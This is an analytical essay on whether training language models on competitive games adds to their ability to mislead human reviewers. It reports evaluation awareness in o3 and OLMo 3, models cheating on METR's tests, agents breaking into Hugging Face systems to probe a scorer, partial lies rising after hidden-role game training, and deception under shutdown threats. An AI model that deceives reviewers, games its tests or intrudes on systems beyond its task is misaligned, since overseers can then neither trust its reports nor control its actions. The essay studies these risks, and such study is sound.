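Suppose a model trained with both human feedback and competitive self-play gets an unsupported claim past its reviewer in 12 reports out of 100, while a copy trained the same way but without the games does so in 10. In this invented example, the total risk is 12 in 100, and the marginal risk of the games is the difference, 2 in 100. The marginal risk can be close to zero even if models are very good at exploiting evaluators, and it is the number a developer needs when deciding whether to drop the games.

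The risk that competitive training adds also depends on what the developer would do instead. A developer who drops the games will probably use the computing time for something else, such as programming tasks with automatic grading. If those tasks also teach a model to think about graders, dropping the games reduces the risk by less than it seems to.

### Evaluator modeling without known game training

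Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown in models whose developers have not attributed it to competitive games. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) trace it through a stage of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and preceded any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends, the share of responses in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of that kind. OpenAI first reported the increase in September 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

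The model also reasoned more about how someone might reward, grade or monitor its work, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. This happened on ordinary capability tests too, and longer reasoning doesn't explain it. But after the training, the model was not significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it to. They suggest that its propensity to metagame may have changed rather than its capability. If so, the training elicited or redirected a skill the model already had. In the test they examined most closely, the model misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start, even though it thought more about oversight.

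The open model OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from every stage of its training, which makes it easier to see where awareness of being tested comes from. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, gave these checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial requests. After pretraining, the model mentioned a possible test in about 1% of its reasoning. The rate rose sharply when the model learned to imitate another model's answers, probably because 21% of the imitated answers to safety-related prompts mentioned a test. It fell when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that OLMo's training may not resemble that of leading commercial models.

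Other sources of evaluation awareness also have no obvious connection to games. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that the ability to distinguish tests from real use grows predictably with model size. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to suspecting that a situation was fake.

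Knowing about a test is different from exploiting it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found a model exploiting its tests in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

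A month later, agents running OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the evaluation's automated scorer, not to steal the answers. The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents went to great lengths to model this evaluator even though nobody had presented it to them as an opponent.

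Both scorers were software, so it is unclear how well these models would predict a person. It is also unclear where the behavior came from. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't list the tasks in o3's training. If those tasks included competitive games, competitive training could account for part of the rise from 2% to 20.6%.

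### One model before and after hidden-role games

There is one fairly direct comparison of a model before and after game training, by He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They took a version of Qwen3-4B that already followed instructions and trained it on three games in which some players hide who they are or what they know. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. They also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of assistant conversations in which the model has an incentive to conceal bad news.

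Before training, the model told outright falsehoods in 62% of these conversations. This fell to 47% after imitation and to 31% after 240 updates of reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, in which the model concealed something or equivocated, rose from 27% to 45%. The model therefore deceived about as often after reinforcement learning (76%) as before it (74%). In the games, players with something to hide also made fewer statements they knew to be false and more accusations against players they knew to be innocent, which the game record couldn't refute.

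Whether this is better or worse for a reviewer depends on what she can catch. Suppose she notices half of all outright falsehoods but only a tenth of partial lies. Deception would then get past her in about 48% of conversations before the reinforcement learning and 56% after it, even though outright falsehoods had become rarer. If she noticed half of each kind, the figure would hardly change. (An omission may also do less harm than a false statement, which this calculation ignores.)

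He and colleagues did not train a copy of the model for the same number of updates on tasks without an opponent, so it isn't clear that the competition caused the shift. But the shift suggests that a habit learned in games can show up in ordinary assistant work.

The gains in deceptive play were narrower. After 180 updates, the model's win rate when it had something to hide had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma, but against a model it had not trained against, its win rate was 37.5% both before and after. When it played on the side trying to find out who was hiding something, its win rate against the same unfamiliar model rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. Detecting deception therefore transferred better than deceiving did, although part of the gain in detection games came from coordinating votes with teammates.

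### Why the games may add little

Human-feedback training aims at the right target, which is people's approval. Anything a model learns about reviewers from poker is a by-product.

There may also be little left to learn. People are inconsistent, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a reviewer who reads the same report on two occasions gives it the same verdict 80% of the time, and all reports are equally borderline for her. If her more likely verdict on a report has probability $p$, then

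$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.8$$

and $p$ is about 0.89. Even a perfect model of this reviewer would be right only 89% of the time. A model that already predicts 85% of her verdicts could gain at most four points from games or from anything else.

Models don't seem to need game training to deceive. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports premeditated deception in repeated games by current leading models with no targeted training for it, though the classification relies on plans the models wrote down themselves. In *Lying to Win* (2026), none of three models deceived in a guessing game without any threat, and adding a definition of losing raised the rate to only 1.28% at most. A threat of shutdown raised it to 27% in one model and 42% in another, while the third still never deceived. Because these were changes to prompts, they show how models react to a contest, not what training on thousands of contests would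 do.

Winning may also be a poor training signal. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for their side's result in six games of hidden roles or hidden information. Progress was erratic. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. Gains on the training games were steadier in the study by He and colleagues, perhaps because their model had first imitated winning turns, or because they compared eight plays of each starting position, which removes much of the luck of the deal.

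The argument about the target is weaker than it sounds because the reward usually reflects only what works on raters on average, while games against varied opponents could teach a model to tell individuals apart. The ceiling limits how well a model can predict a reviewer, not how often it acts on its predictions, so a model near the ceiling could still use its skill much more often. In o3's training, for example, remarks about being in an alignment test became ten times as common with no significant improvement in the ability to recognize such tests.

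### Why they may add a lot

Unlike most evaluators, an opponent can adapt during training, so a trick that works in one batch of games may fail in the next. Games with hidden information also reward a player for concealing things from other players and changing their beliefs. A model trained only on ratings of single answers gets much less practice at either.

Games are also easy to run in large numbers. For each update, He and colleagues ran eight games from each of 36 starting positions, so 180 updates took 51,840 games. The rules of the game determined every result. A person who needed three minutes to judge each game would have taken almost 2,600 hours.

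The rules also reveal what each player is hiding, which human ratings don't. Zhang and colleagues used this information to reward models for correctly inferring hidden roles from a transcript. In Avalon, a game of secret teams, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its accuracy improved much more after three days of discussion than after one, so the model seems to have learned to use evidence as it accumulated. Zhang and colleagues also report that people rated their trained models' behavior as more persuasive. Their manuscript is somewhat unfinished, with one curve marked as a placeholder, but the improvement appears in several model families.

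The number of games is less of an advantage than it seems, because human-feedback training also scales once a reward model replaces the raters. Training on more games also doesn't necessarily improve performance elsewhere. Between 180 and 240 updates, He and colleagues' model kept improving at the games it trained on, while its win rate at three other games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%. In a second run of the same recipe, the win rate at those other games had fallen back to 38.1% by 180 updates, slightly below its level at the start of reinforcement learning.

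As for resisting opponents, the model's deceptive play improved only against the opponent it trained with. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly rates two older, specialized agents as minimal risks because their methods can't work outside a game's structure. That is a good reason not to worry about a program that only plays Liar's Poker, but it applies much less to a language model, which can use the same words in a game and in a report.

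Zhang and colleagues' results on inferring hidden roles are harder to dismiss, but the models learned from correct answers about other players, not from competition. A developer could therefore train a model this way without any win-or-lose reward.

### Adding or multiplying

Both cases so far treat the effect of games as a fixed amount on top of the effect of human feedback. If $E$ is the share of reports in which a model gets something undeserved past its reviewer, this additive model is

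$$E=E_0+f+g$$

where $E_0$ is the rate without either kind of training, $f$ is what human feedback adds and $g$ is what games add. On this view, one can measure $g$ in a model that has had no human-feedback training and expect the same $g$ in one that has.

But skill at reading a reviewer does no harm unless the model uses it, and a model that tries to mislead her will often fail without skill. This suggests multiplying:

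$$E=u\,s$$

Let $u$ be the share of reports in which the model tries to deceive the reviewer, and $s$ the share of those attempts that succeed. As an invented example, suppose training on competitive games raises $s$ from 50% to 60% without changing $u$, while rewarding the model for approval raises $u$ from 1% to 20% without changing $s$.

| | Without games | With games | Added by games |
|---|---|---|---|
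| No reward for approval | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| Reward for approval | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

Games increase exploitation by a fifth in both rows, but the same gain in skill adds twenty times as many percentage points once the model has an incentive to use it. The difference in points matters more to a reviewer because she has to deal with the number of bad reports. A researcher who tested the games on the first model and assumed an additive effect would predict 10.1% for the fully trained model and miss nearly all of the harm the games add.

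The effect could be small even with multiplication, because human feedback might teach much of the same skill as the games. If human feedback alone raised $s$ to 70% and adding games raised it only to 71%, the games would add 0.2 points. So the marginal risk depends heavily on how much the two kinds of training overlap.

Games could also change $u$. In the bottom row of the table, raising $u$ from 20% to 25% with no gain in skill would add 2.5 points, more than the gain in skill added.

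The multiplicative model seems closer to the truth, because exploitation needs both an attempt and some means of success. The o3 results are also easier to describe with two quantities than with one, since o3 thought about evaluation more often without getting better at recognizing it. However, those results concern awareness of tests, not success at misleading anyone. To choose between the models, researchers need exploitation rates for all four cells of the table. The four-arm experiment would provide them if researchers ran it on both a pretrained model and one with human-feedback training.

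### When games could lower the risk

Games can also reduce exploitation. If they raise $s$ from 50% to 60% but lower $u$ from 20% to 15%, the exploitation rate falls from 10% to 9%. With that gain in skill, games lower the rate whenever they bring $u$ below about 16.7%.

Debate training can discourage attempts to mislead when a critic has a reason to expose the solver's errors, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. An attempt is worth less to the solver if the critic is likely to expose it, so training should lead to fewer attempts.

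Another kind of competitive training, which doesn't involve debate, has made models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests to make the defender give a harmful answer or refuse something harmless. The defender tries to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. Automatic classifiers or reward models score the exchange, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains on safety and refusals. In models already trained with human feedback, this self-play reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

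The researchers also prove that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to any prompt. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always score at least that. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, the defender gains by giving it, and unlike a critic in a debate, the attacker has no way to point this out.

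The effect on overseers is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained the same weights to attack and to defend, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of a model trained only to attack. A prompt that casts the model as an attacker might elicit that skill. The defender's opponent is whoever writes the prompt, which in ordinary use is a person, so this game comes closer than any other in the research so far to presenting users as opponents. The penalty for refusing harmless requests should limit how suspicious the model becomes, but the study measured safety and general ability, not how well the model predicts its users.

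The effect of the games can also change sign depending on what training they replace. Training on graded tasks made o3 reason more about graders, and more reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made OLMo mention tests more often. If a developer replaced cooperative or team games, in which much of the reward comes from sharing information, with more graded or checkable tasks, the model could think about its evaluators more.

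### What developers have disclosed

Estimating the marginal risk for a model in public use would require knowing whether its developer trained it on competitive games. Google DeepMind has disclosed competitive training of a general-purpose model. Kenton and colleagues ran their debates on a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, but they present this as research and do not say that any released Gemini model had such training. Most other game experiments on language models were run outside the large developers and used small open models. Meta described Cicero's training in detail, but built Cicero only to play Diplomacy.

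OpenAI's account of o3 describes in detail how the model's reasoning changed but gives little information about the tasks that changed it. It mentions games as a setting where researchers saw reasoning about grading and oversight increase, but doesn't present them as the cause. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs. METR's reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident don't identify a training source either, and OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from the second report.

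A developer may use competitive training without saying so. Liu and colleagues propose their method as a replacement for standard safety training. A developer could adopt it, or add bargaining and debate to a larger mixture of tasks, without any visible sign in the finished model. For uses outside research, He and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains social agents on game outcomes monitor how the agents' deception changes both in and out of the games. If a developer published those results, along with the share of its reinforcement learning in which one agent gained from another's loss, outsiders would have at least a rough basis for estimating what the games had added.
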